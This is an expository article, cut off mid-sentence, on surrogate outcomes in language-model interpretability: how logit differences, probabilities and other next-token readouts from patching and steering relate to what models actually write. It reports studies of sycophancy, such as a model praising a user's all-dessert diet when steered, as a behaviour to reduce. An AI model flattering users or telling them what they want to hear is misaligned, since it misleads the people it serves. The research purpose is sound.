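# Surrogate Outcomes in Causal Tests of Language Model Internals

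## Interventions, target outcomes and surrogates

A surrogate outcome is a measure that researchers use in place of the outcome they care about. Medical trials have used surrogates for decades, for example by recording blood pressure instead of waiting for strokes. Research on language model internals uses them too, usually without calling them surrogates. Researchers change a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) and look at a quick score, such as how much more likely the model now is to give one answer than another. From that score, they draw conclusions about behavior, such as that the model deceives less, flatters less or refuses more.

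Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who do most of this work, have treated behavior as the target from the start. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) counts a network as understood when people can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior or to reach practical goals such as controlling it. By that standard, a quick score is useful only if it tracks the behavior.

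### From activations to text

A language model turns each token of a prompt (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back to them, so the model keeps a running sum at every token position, called the residual stream. The layers add to this sum through attention heads, which move information from one position to another, and MLPs, which are blocks of neurons that work on one position at a time.

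At the last position the model rescales the final sum into a vector z. It also holds a fixed vector u(t) for every token t in its vocabulary. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, set out the remaining steps. The logit of a token, its raw score as the next token, is a dot product:

logit(t) = z · u(t)

A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

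P(t) = exp(logit(t)) / Σ exp(logit(s)), with the sum running over all tokens s

Suppose the prompt is "The Colosseum is in" and the vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits of 5 for "Rome", 4 for "Italy" and 3 for "Paris". Softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 10 to all three logits would change nothing, because only the gaps between them matter. The denominator is the same for every token, so it cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another:

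log P(t) − log P(s) = logit(t) − logit(s) = z · (u(t) − u(s))

This quantity is the logit difference. For "Rome" against "Paris" it is 2, which makes "Rome" about 7.4 times as probable as "Paris". The logit difference is a readout, a number that researchers compute from activations or next-token scores, not from text the model writes.

To produce text, the model picks a token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable one, here "Rome". Sampling picks at random according to the probabilities, so it would pick "Rome" in about two runs out of three. Before sampling, many systems divide the logits by a number called the temperature. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "Rome" to 0.87, and as the temperature approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding. The model then appends the chosen token to the prompt and repeats the computation for the next one.

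### Patching, ablation and steering

An intervention is a change to a model's activations, made to see what it causes. Activation patching is an intervention that copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs. In the first, the model processes a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher stores its activations. In the second, the model processes a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in". In the third, it processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation, such as the output of one attention head, with the stored value. If the answer moves from Rome toward Paris, that component matters for the answer.

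Zhang and Nanda recommend scoring a patch by the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome", rescaled so that the corrupted run scores 0 and the clean run scores 1. In the invented example above, the logit difference is −2 in the corrupted run. If it is +4 in the clean run and +1 in the patched run, the patch scores 0.5. The parts of the model that a patch can locate depend on the pair of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that process the landmark, whereas patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates those that process the language.

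Ablation removes an activation rather than replacing it with one from a chosen prompt. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for the model. They describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the two together by raising the logit of "Prize". Zeroing the head's output leaves the neuron with only "Peace" as input, so the logit of "Prize" falls.

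Steering adds a chosen direction, the steering vector, to a model's activations while it runs. The best-known method is contrastive activation addition, from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They make two copies of a multiple-choice question, the first ending in the letter of the answer that shows the behavior and the second in the letter of the other answer. They record the residual stream at that letter in both copies, subtract the second from the first, and average the differences over many questions to get the steering vector. During a conversation, they add a multiple of this vector at every position after the user's prompt. In one example, a user proposes eating only dessert at every meal. Llama 2 calls this a great idea when the sycophancy vector is added, but declines to recommend the diet when it is subtracted.

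### What counts as a surrogate

Drug regulation has the most developed vocabulary for the problem. The glossary of the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a joint product of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the National Institutes of Health, defines a clinical outcome as one that reflects how a person "feels, functions or survives". A surrogate endpoint substitutes for a direct measure of that. The official US definition stands in section 507(e)(9) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and the FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* reproduces it. A surrogate endpoint is a marker, such as a laboratory measurement or a physical sign, that "is not itself a direct measurement of clinical benefit" and that meets one of two grades of evidence:

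- It "is known to predict clinical benefit", in which case it can support traditional approval of a drug.
- It "is reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit", in which case it can support accelerated approval. The maker must then confirm the benefit in later trials.

The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group calls a measure a candidate surrogate endpoint while its ability to predict clinical benefit is still being evaluated. Acceptance also depends on the setting. The FDA allows bone mineral density as the main endpoint for an osteoporosis drug in men, but only after the drug has been shown to reduce spinal fractures in postmenopausal women.

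For language models, the target outcome is the behavior or harm that a study's claim is about, and a surrogate outcome is a measure used in its place. The same measure can be either, depending on the claim. If researchers use patching to find which attention head raises the logit of "Paris", that logit is the target outcome and they need no surrogate. If they then use the logit to support a claim about what the model will tell its users, it becomes a surrogate outcome.

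Suppose a team has a steering vector meant to reduce sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The team gives the model a few hundred questions in which a user states an opinion and asks which of two options, A or B, is right, where one option agrees with the user. With and without the vector, the team measures the logit of the agreeing letter minus the logit of the other. The difference falls by 2 with the vector, and the team reports that the vector reduces sycophancy. This claim is about free conversation, where the model isn't given two letters to choose from. Sycophancy in free conversation is the target outcome, and the A/B logit difference is so far only a candidate surrogate outcome.

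### Four notions that are easy to confuse with it

**A correlate** varies with the target outcome. If the model flatters most on the topics where its A/B score is highest, the score helps a researcher predict where flattery will occur. But lowering the score may not reduce flattery, since the vector may change the score through a mechanism that doesn't affect the replies, such as disturbing how the model handles answer letters. A surrogate must meet a stronger requirement, which is to predict how an intervention changes the target outcome.

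A **mediator** lies on the causal path from the intervention to the outcome. In the "Nobel Peace" circuit, the neuron is a mediator because the head affects the prediction of "Prize" through it. The A/B score does not mediate the vector's effect on free conversation, because the model computes it in response to a multiple-choice question that plays no part in its other conversations. If the score predicts the model's replies in those conversations, it does so because the vector acts on mechanisms that produce both.

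**A proxy objective** is a score that a model is trained to increase, whereas a surrogate outcome need not be used in training. Developers often train chat models against a reward model, a second network that has learned which replies people prefer. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, find that most sycophancy is already present before this stage, which many researchers have blamed for it. A surrogate outcome becomes more like a proxy objective when researchers use it to choose settings. Yang and colleagues steer at the layer where the vector can move the A/B score furthest, and Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, tune the strength of each vector on a similar score. A setting chosen this way may look better on the score than in conversation.

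A **surrogate model** is an open model that researchers study in place of a closed one. Chlenski and colleagues use "surrogate" in this sense and ask whether a measurement on one model predicts the same measurement on another. With a surrogate outcome, the question is whether one measurement predicts a different measurement on the same model. A study that makes both substitutions needs evidence for each.

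### Why researchers settle for a surrogate

Medical trials usually use a surrogate because the target outcome is rare, or slow and expensive to measure. According to the FDA, enough trials have shown that lowering systolic blood pressure lowers the risk of stroke, so a new trial can measure blood pressure instead of strokes, in fewer people and over a shorter time. IFP, a US think tank, also says that some clinical outcomes are difficult to observe ethically.

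Developers train models against the worst behaviors, which makes those behaviors rare and hard to study. If a model deceives its user in one in 10,000 conversations, a researcher needs about 100,000 conversations to see ten cases, and many more to tell whether an intervention has halved the rate. Researchers can measure a logit difference on every prompt, even when the behavior never appears in the text.

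A more everyday reason to use a surrogate is that it takes less work to measure. The model can score an A/B question in one pass, but a 200-token reply takes 200 passes in sequence and then has to be read, now usually by an LLM judge, a language model that scores text another model has written. Yang and colleagues ran 300 A/B questions at every layer and steering strength of their smallest model, SmolLM3, which has 36 layers. With six strengths, that comes to about 65,000 steered questions. For free text they used 20 prompts and every third layer, which makes fewer than 1,500 replies. Still, the whole A/B sweep on that model took about five hours on one graphics card, whereas a stroke trial can take years. For a behavior as common as sycophancy, the target outcome is mostly just inconvenient to measure, and researchers can nearly always check a sample.

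### The sycophancy vector in practice

Kelkar and colleagues ran an experiment very similar to the team's on two open models, Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B. They asked each of 300 philosophy questions in both answer orders because Gemma had a strong bias toward option A. On Qwen, a vector built by the contrastive recipe lowered the A/B logit difference by 1.97 from 3.00. The share of agreeing answers fell by 20.9 percentage points from 84%.

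Kelkar and colleagues also tried vectors for roles such as "Skeptic". In one example, a user writing as John Locke asks Gemma to evaluate his view that knowledge comes from experience. The unsteered model flatters him and agrees, while the model steered toward "Skeptic" respectfully disagrees. Yet steering did not change the model's A/B answer on the same item, though it may have changed the underlying logits. They list as a limitation that they did not systematically evaluate sycophancy in free responses.

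The target outcome also includes more than the score measures. The instructions Yang and colleagues gave their judge cover agreement with dubious claims, flattery of mediocre work, approval of bad plans, mirroring of opinions and giving in to pressure, but the A/B questions test only mirroring. Less agreement is also not the same as less sycophancy. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports a test of a steering vector on both sides of each topic. On one class of opinion questions, agreement fell by 92% for one side and 75% for the other. Agreement with correct statements of hard fact also fell, by 20%, which does not benefit the user.

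Experiments that measured both outcomes have produced mixed results. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate free replies, and the ratings moved in the intended direction for all seven behaviors they tested. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, found that effects on the options' logits carried over unevenly to free text. In one setting on SmolLM3, Yang and colleagues found that the A/B score fell by 1.00 in log-odds while judged sycophancy in free text rose by 26.5 points out of 100. The team's vector lowers the A/B logit difference by 2, but these experiments don't settle when such a drop is evidence that the model will flatter its users less.

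## What logit, probability and confidence scores record

A drop of 2 in the A/B logit difference may or may not change the model's answer. Suppose the model chooses only between the two letters. If the difference starts at 3, the probability of the letter that agrees with the user falls from 95% to 73%, so under greedy decoding the model still agrees. If the difference starts at 1, the probability falls from 73% to 27%, and the model switches to the other letter. Researchers who report logits would call the two effects equal. Those who report probabilities would call the second about twice as large, and those who count answers would find an effect only in the second case.

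### The formulas

All the common readouts come from the same list of logits. For an answer token t and a competing token s, with natural logarithms throughout:

- The probability is P(t), from the softmax formula.
- The log-probability is log P(t). For an answer of several tokens, researchers add up the log-probability of each token given the ones before it. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) scores numbers this way, because the first token alone may not separate 128 from 135.
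- The logit difference is logit(t) − logit(s).
- The log-odds are log(P(t) / (1 − P(t))). They compare t with all other tokens taken together.
- The KL divergence is Σ P(s) log(P(s) / Q(s)), with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. P is the reference distribution, usually that of the unmodified model, and Q is the distribution after the intervention. It is zero only if the two are identical.
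- Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the top-scoring answer is correct. The flip rate is the share on which the intervention changes the top-scoring answer.

In the same three-token vocabulary, the logits are 5 for "Rome", 4 for "Italy" and 3 for "Paris". The table shows what happens to each readout when an intervention moves only one of these logits by 2.

| Intervention | Logit difference, Rome − Paris | P(Rome) | log P(Rome) | Log-odds of Rome | KL divergence | Greedy choice |
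|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Rome" +2 | +2 | +27 points | +0.34 | +2.00 | 0.33 | Rome |
| "Paris" −2 | +2 | +6 points | +0.08 | +0.26 | 0.10 | Rome |
| "Italy" +2 | 0 | −41 points | −0.94 | −1.74 | 0.45 | Italy |

The logit difference can rise by the same amount whether the right answer's logit goes up or the wrong answer's goes down. It is also unaffected by the change to "Italy", the only one of the three that alters what the model writes. The KL divergence reflects all three changes, but it is never negative, so it doesn't show whether "Rome" became more or less likely.

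A logit difference between two tokens does not show whether another token scores higher than both, and a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of other tokens. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with the options labeled Q, Z, R and X. In some models, the middle layers first gave high scores to A, B, C and D, which were not among the options, and only later layers switched to the right letters. A logit difference between Q and Z would not have revealed this. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore report both probabilities and logits. Probabilities compare a token with the whole vocabulary, while logits show when a component lowers the score of a token whose probability is already near zero.

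Some tasks have more than one right answer. If a war began in 1732 and the model has to complete the year in which it ended, any two-digit number above 32 is correct. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) points out that the logit difference is poorly suited to such tasks, because logits aren't normalized and their sums mean little. It instead uses the probability difference, the total probability of the right answers minus that of the wrong ones. *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports this measure alongside the logit difference when raw logits could be misleading.

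### The same change on different scales

*Forbidden Facts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a change that is small on one scale and large on another. When a token's probability rises from 99% to 99.9999%, it gains less than one percentage point and its log-probability rises by only 0.01. Yet its log-odds rise by 9.22, as does its logit if the other logits stay fixed. When the probability falls from 1% to 0.0001%, it again changes by less than one point, but the log-probability falls by 9.21, almost as much as the log-odds. Probability is therefore insensitive to large changes in log-odds near both zero and one, while log-probability is insensitive to them only near one.

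Log-odds have this property because the odds of a token are its own exponentiated logit divided by the sum of all the others:

P(t) / (1 − P(t)) = exp(logit(t)) / Σ exp(logit(s)), with the sum running over all s other than t

Adding c to logit(t) multiplies the odds of token t by exp(c), so its log-odds rise by exactly c, whatever its starting probability. The change in probability, however, depends on where the token starts. For c = 2, the odds grow 7.4-fold. A token that starts at 0.15% then rises by about 1 point to 1.1%, one that starts at 15% rises by about 42 points to 57%, and one that starts at 99% rises by less than 1 point.

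Heimersheim and Nanda argue that logits are the natural unit for studying components because, apart from the final rescaling, whatever a component writes to the residual stream adds a fixed amount to the logit difference. An attention head that always adds 1 in favor of "Mary" over "John" gets a score of 1 on every prompt, but its effect on the probability of "Mary" depends on what all the other components have done. This doesn't make logits a good unit for measuring behavior, since a person who reads the model's answers sees tokens drawn from the probabilities.

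### How the readout changed a finding

In 2023, the choice of readout affected a leading hypothesis about where language models store facts. Meng and colleagues had proposed that a model recalls a fact in its middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject (the last token of "Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower is in"). They corrupted the subject by adding random noise to its token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, and scored patches by probability.

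Zhang and Nanda repeated the patching on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of factual prompts. They restored the MLP outputs of five neighboring layers at a time, at each token position, and added up the effects over all layers. Then they divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens. When they corrupted prompts by swapping in another subject, this ratio was 4.33 by probability and 1.22 by logit difference. When they used random noise, it was 1.74 by probability and 0.77 by logit difference. Under noise, the same interventions therefore had a larger total effect at the last subject token than at the middle ones when measured by probability, but a smaller one when measured by logit difference.

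Zhang and Nanda also found that probability can hide components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". They corrupted the prompt by changing the second "John" to "Mary", which lowered the average probability of the original answer to 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than another 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect lay two standard deviations from the mean, here below −0.027. One head known to oppose the right answer had an effect of −0.022, so they did not detect it using probability, although they did using the logit difference. They then replaced all the names with unrelated ones, which left the right answer with a probability of 0.0005. They still detected both known opposing heads using the logit difference, but neither using probability.

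### Exploring and confirming

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous readouts for exploring a model, when researchers patch components one at a time to see which ones matter. Usually many components contribute to an answer, and no single one determines it. If six heads each add 1 to a logit difference that starts at −5.5, patching any one of them alone doesn't change the answer, so all six seem unimportant when scored by accuracy. If a researcher adds the patches one after another, keeping the earlier ones in place, the answer flips at the sixth head, which then seems solely responsible. Scoring by logit difference gives each head a score of 1.

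They consider discrete readouts a good fit for confirming a hypothesis. At that stage, the researcher patches all the relevant components together, expects something close to a yes or no, and in some sense wants to know whether the model gets the answer right. This advice fits the distinction between surrogate and target outcomes, with a continuous score used to find candidates and a score closer to the behavior used to test them. Accuracy on a single token still differs from free-text generation, where decoding thresholds apply at every token.

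They also advise computing several readouts, since each takes little extra compute once the model has run, and they treat agreement among them as stronger evidence than any one alone. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how far such agreement can be trusted. Geng and colleagues studied circuits, sets of components and connections supposed to carry out a task. Researchers usually score a circuit by replacing the activations outside it and checking how much the model's output changes. The study compared pairs of same-sized circuits that automated methods had found in pretrained models for four tasks. It classed a circuit as better if it gave better answers on new prompts, which on most tasks meant matching the full model's answers more often.

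When the replacement activations came from other prompts, the KL divergence favored the worse circuit in 18.0% of pairs, the logit difference in 16.4% and the probability difference in 17.6%. Changing the readout therefore made little difference, but using zeros as the replacement raised the KL divergence's error rate to 41.2%. Across all types of replacement, all three readouts favored the worse circuit in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons. In most of these, the favored circuit's answers were only slightly worse, but in 144 they were worse by at least 5 percentage points.

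The threshold is part of the explanation, because a small change in scores can flip a nearly tied answer, while a large change can leave the answer unchanged when one option is well ahead. The replaced activations were another cause. In 100 selected cases, Geng and colleagues restored some of the full model's activations outside the circuits, and the KL divergence then favored the better circuit in 96. All three readouts summarize the same runs, so their agreement is weak evidence if the intervention distorts those runs.

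### The fraction recovered

Researchers often rescale the effect of a patch, as in the earlier Paris example, so that they can average it over prompts:

fraction recovered = (LD(patched) − LD(corrupted)) / (LD(clean) − LD(corrupted))

LD is the logit difference. The result is a percentage of a gap between logits, not of the behavior. In the Paris example, the logit difference was −2 in the corrupted run and +4 in the clean run. A patch that damaged the model so badly that every token became equally likely would have a logit difference of 0, making the fraction recovered 2/6, or 33%. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of this kind of false positive and suggest checking the score of each answer separately.

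The fraction can also fall below 0 or rise above 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit with a score of 3.48, where 1 would match the full model. The higher score doesn't make the circuit a better explanation, since it may have left out components that normally lower the answer's score. *Query Circuits* (2025) proposes a measure that penalizes fractions above 1. It is 1 − min(|1 − f|, 1), where f is the fraction recovered. Values of 0.8 and 1.2 for f both give 0.8, and any value of 2 or more gives 0.

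A small denominator can also inflate the percentage recovered. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the published circuit for the "John and Mary" task, which had recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. On individual prompts they found values in the tens of thousands of percent. The overall score also depended on whether they averaged before or after dividing. If the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1, averaging first gives 98%. Dividing first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average to 538%. One remedy is to drop prompts with small denominators, as *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) does, keeping 229 of 256 pairs in one test. The result then holds only for prompts on which the corruption made a clear difference.

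### Three things called confidence

A claim that an intervention makes a model more confident can refer to any of three quantities. One is the probability of the answer token. Another is the entropy of the distribution, −Σ P(s) log P(s), which is low when a few tokens have most of the probability. The third is the confidence expressed in the model's output, such as "almost certain" or "8 out of 10".

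On a single prompt, entropy can change while the probability of the answer stays the same. Suppose "Rome" has a probability of 60%. If "Italy" holds the other 40%, the entropy is 0.67, but if 40 other tokens hold 1% each, it is 2.15. Entropy also doesn't depend on which token is most likely, so an intervention that swapped the scores of "Rome" and "Paris" would leave it unchanged. It also counts two wordings of one answer as different outcomes. To avoid this, researchers use semantic entropy. They sample several replies, group those with the same meaning and compute the entropy over the groups.

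A model's stated confidence is only loosely related to its logits or probabilities. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 30 open models answer questions and rate their own confidence from 0 to 10. On eight classification tasks, they compared the rating with the probability of the chosen option. The two correlated at 0.48 when averaged for each combination of task, model and prompt, but the mean correlation across individual questions was only 0.135. Models trained to follow instructions often had probabilities near 1 and ratings near the top of the scale, which left little variation to compare.

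These are correlations in unmodified models. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) intervened on activations in Gemma 3 27B while it picked a confidence class for its own earlier answers to trivia questions. The activation just before the answer produces the scores of the first answer token. Steering, patching or averaging out this activation affected the stated confidence no more than the same interventions at a control position. Intervening at the line break just after the answer had a strong effect. Six measures based on the answer's log-probability together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%.

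The prompt already contained the answer, so the interventions could not change its text. The null result shows that the model makes little use of that one position when it states its confidence, but it doesn't show what would happen to the stated confidence if an intervention also changed the answer. Still, a researcher who wants to make a model's statements of confidence more honest can't rely on the answer's log-probability as a surrogate. However, the average log-probability separated right from wrong answers slightly better than stated confidence did, with a score of 0.75 against 0.71, where 0.5 is chance.

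Confidence can also affect what a model does. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B four-option questions with a fifth option to abstain. Changing from the strongest steering toward low confidence to the strongest steering toward high confidence cut abstentions from 66.5% to 7.0%. They attributed 67% of this effect to a shift of probability from the fifth option to the others. But under greedy decoding the model abstains when the fifth option has the highest probability, so the shift and the abstentions are both measured from the same probabilities. A more independent test used confidence from a separate prompt that didn't offer the fifth option. When this confidence was 0.1 higher, GPT-4o's chance of abstaining was about 12 percentage points lower. Stated confidence also predicted abstention independently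 of this measure in all four models, which suggests that neither measure can replace the other.

### When the logit is the target outcome

Some claims, like the earlier one about which head raises the logit of "Paris", are about the scores themselves. If c(i) is the rescaled contribution of component i to the final vector z, then

logit(t) − logit(s) = Σ c(i) · (u(t) − u(s))

Direct logit attribution splits a logit into terms, each of which is the direct contribution of one component. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) applies it to a small transformer that predicts an elliptic curve's rank, which is a whole number. In this model, attention heads account for less than 15% of the variance in the logits.

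Wang and colleagues made a similar claim about a chat model, Llama 2 7B. They told it to complete a fact in one word but forbade the right word, for example "California" for the state with the Golden Gate Bridge. They split the final residual stream into 1,057 parts and ranked these by their direct effect on the log-odds of the right answer. Copying in the top 35 parts from runs with the ban lowered the log-odds as much as copying in all of them. If the claim is only about which components suppress a token's score, no other outcome needs to be measured.

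The claim still has to specify whether the effect is direct, indirect or total. A component can affect a logit directly, and indirectly through later components that read its output. When researchers disable a head, later heads often compensate for part of the lost effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which later heads restored about 0.7 of it. At that rate, a head that directly adds 1 to a logit would have a total effect of only 0.3. Patching part of an activation can also change a logit through a pathway that is dormant in normal use.

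Component scores led Wang and colleagues to suspect a failure, which they then confirmed in the model's answers. They noticed that one of the suppressing heads attended to the word "California" even when that word wasn't forbidden. So they forbade the irrelevant word "floor" and described the model in its instructions as an assistant "from California". The probability of the right answer fell from 96.3% to 17.7%, and the model's top answer became "San Francisco".

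## From next-token scores to written text

Describing the model as an assistant "from California" moved its scores far enough to change its answer. Whether a shift in scores changes a written reply depends on how the model picks each token and on what it writes afterwards.

### Decoding thresholds

Suppose a model is about to answer a question, and only "Yes" and "No" are plausible first tokens. If d is the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No", then

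P(Yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

One intervention moves d from −4 to −1, which raises the probability of "Yes" from 1.8% to 26.9%. Under greedy decoding the model still writes "No", and the full text stays the same unless the intervention changes a later token. A second intervention moves d only a fifteenth as far, from −0.1 to +0.1. This raises the probability of "Yes" from just 47.5% to 52.5%, but the greedy answer switches from "No" to "Yes".

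Sampling at temperature 1 reverses the order, because the first intervention then adds 25 percentage points to the share of "Yes" answers and the second adds only 5. The table shows this share under several settings.

| Decoding | d from −4 to −1 | d from −0.1 to +0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 1.8% → 26.9% | 47.5% → 52.5% |
| Temperature 1, nucleus 0.9 | 0% → 26.9% | 47.5% → 52.5% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.03% → 11.9% | 45.0% → 55.0% |
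| Temperature 0.2 | 0.0% → 0.7% | 37.8% → 62.2% |
| Greedy | 0% → 0% | 0% → 100% |

Nucleus sampling, in the second row, keeps only the most probable tokens needed to reach a set total probability, such as 90%. Before the first intervention, "No" has a probability of 98.2%, so the sampler discards "Yes". Afterwards, "No" falls to 73.1% and "Yes" becomes possible. An intervention's effect on text therefore depends on the decoding settings, and two teams using the same model and vector with different settings can disagree about which intervention works better.

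Under greedy decoding, a longer reply stays the same only if the top token at every position keeps its lead over every other token. The lead is probably large at most positions, but a flip at a single near-tie is enough to make the reply diverge. If each position had an independent 1% chance of flipping, only about 13% of 200-token replies would stay word for word the same.

### How early tokens alter later ones

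Once the model has written a token, it computes everything after it from a different prompt. For a behavior B, such as endorsing the user's claim,

P(B) = Σ P(t) · P(B | t), with the sum running over all possible first tokens t

A readout at the first position measures P(t) but not P(B | t), the chance that a reply starting with t goes on to show the behavior. Suppose replies that open with "Yes" endorse the claim 95% of the time and those that open with "No" do so 5% of the time. Under sampling, the second intervention above raises the rate of endorsement by 4.5 points. But if the model often writes "Yes, but" and "No, although", so that both openings lead to endorsement 60% of the time, the same shift does not change that rate. A steering vector acts at every position of the reply, so it may also change the advice in the third sentence without changing the opening word.

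The first token affects whether the answer is correct much more in some models than in others. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) describes an experiment that forced models to begin their solutions to grade-school math problems with tokens of different ranks. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely opening token a probability of 99.5% and the 20th-ranked token about 3 in 10 million. Yet it solved nearly as many problems when it started with the 20th as with the first. In the base version, the share of correct solutions fell from 70% with the first-ranked token to 55% with the 20th. An intervention could therefore greatly change the tuned model's first-token scores with almost no effect on whether it gets the answer right.

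Early tokens do matter for pronouns. In *Agree to Disagree?*, Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025) studied misgendering, the use of the wrong pronoun for a person whose pronouns the prompt has made clear. They sampled several continuations of each prompt from six open models. When the prompt included one more use of the right pronoun, the models tended to be more consistent afterwards. Still, a model sometimes started with the right pronoun and used a wrong one later. Human annotators caught these cases, but the automatic check missed them because it looked only at the first pronoun.

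Some behaviors are easier than others to judge from the opening of a reply. Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) steer Llama 3 8B toward Hindi or Spanish. To measure how far that language has become the default, they subtract the probability of English tokens from the probability of tokens in that language over the first three decoding steps. This seems reasonable for language, since a reply that opens in Hindi will usually stay in Hindi. The first few tokens would be a poor guide to flattery, because a reply about a weak essay can open with praise and then list the essay's faults, or open with a caveat and end by calling the essay brilliant.

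### When the model is about to write something else

Multiple-choice questions look like the safest case, because the answer is a single letter and that letter is what gets scored. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested this in *My Answer is C* on six chat models (three sizes of Llama 2 and three models from Mistral). They used 414 questions about public issues from OpinionQA, a set of US survey questions, and asked each one with the options in ten different orders. For every question, they recorded the option letter with the highest first-token probability. They also let the model write its answer under greedy decoding and used a trained classifier to identify which option the model had chosen in its text. The classifier agreed with human labels on 99% of held-out answers.

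The first-token choice and the written answer differed in 66.2% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and in 13.3% for the 70-billion one. Refusals explain a good part of this. The 7-billion model declined to give an opinion on about half the questions, and the 70-billion model on fewer than a tenth. A considerable amount of the mismatch was unrelated to refusals. The models also often opened with "Sure!" or "Based on the information provided", so the first token wasn't an answer letter. Telling the model to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch in five of the six models but did not remove it. Showing a sample question with "Answer: C" increased the mismatch for most models. With this sample, the largest Llama 2 chose C by first-token score about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

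On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, Wang and colleagues found that the smallest Llama 2 scored 34.9% when graded by its first-token scores and 41.0% when graded by its written answers. Mixtral, the largest of the Mistral models, scored 65.9% and 66.3%, but its two answers differed on 9.0% of questions. Errors in both directions had nearly cancelled, so similar averages don't show that the two methods give the same answers.

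A first token can also mislead when it is a valid option letter. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", where "A" is an article and not the chosen option. Output prefilling addresses this by writing the start of the reply for the model, so that the next token is the answer.

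Newer models write the bare letter more reliably, and this mismatch can disappear. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three Qwen3 models answer reading questions from short notes. The most probable letter matched the greedy answer every time they could extract an answer from the text. The same models failed badly on a slightly more complicated prompt, which quoted a multiple-choice question, including its closing instruction to answer A, B, C or D. The prompt then asked how many of 100 readers would get the question right, and allowed only 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 as a reply. The researchers scored these five numbers at the first position of the reply. On Qwen3 4B, the most probable token there was an answer letter on 118 of 120 items, because the model was about to answer the quoted question before giving its forecast.

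The combined probability of the five numbers had a median of about 10⁻¹⁵. Constrained scoring doesn't show how small this probability was, because it rescales the probabilities of the permitted options to sum to one. Averaged over the three Qwen3 models, the resulting forecasts scored 0.49 at separating readers who were right from readers who were wrong, where 0.5 is chance. When Guo and colleagues started the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the score rose to 0.62. Deleting the quoted instruction stopped the three models from opening with a letter.

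An intervention study that scored only the permitted options could mislead in the same way. It could find a shift of 2 in the logit difference between two of them even though the model's written text didn't change. Guo and colleagues call the total probability of the permitted options the option mass. It is easy to compute, and a low value is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that comparing the options is uninformative. In another of their tests, "True" and "False" had a median total probability of at most 5 in 100 million, yet their relative probabilities still separated right from wrong answers with scores of 0.66 and 0.86 on two datasets.

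Writing the start of the model's reply is only a partial fix. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) reports how likely models are to give a bare whole number when asked to choose one. In most of the instruction-tuned settings kept for analysis, the probability was between 0.21 and nearly 1, but with Mistral 7B it stayed below 0.0001 even after the researchers wrote the start of the answer. Even where this fix works, the score describes how the model finishes a sentence it may never have begun by itself.

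### When scoring and sampling disagree

Subramonian and colleagues worked out how often the two kinds of evaluation should be expected to conflict. In a probability-based evaluation, researchers take a sentence with a gap, such as "Aamari was very stoic. ___ rarely showed any emotion", and find the pronoun that makes the whole sentence most probable. Call it p*. It maximizes

P(p | text before the gap) · P(text after the gap | text before the gap, p)

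In a generation-based evaluation, the model gets only the text before the gap and samples a continuation. Assume that the next token is a pronoun of the right grammatical form. The sampled pronoun then differs from p* with probability

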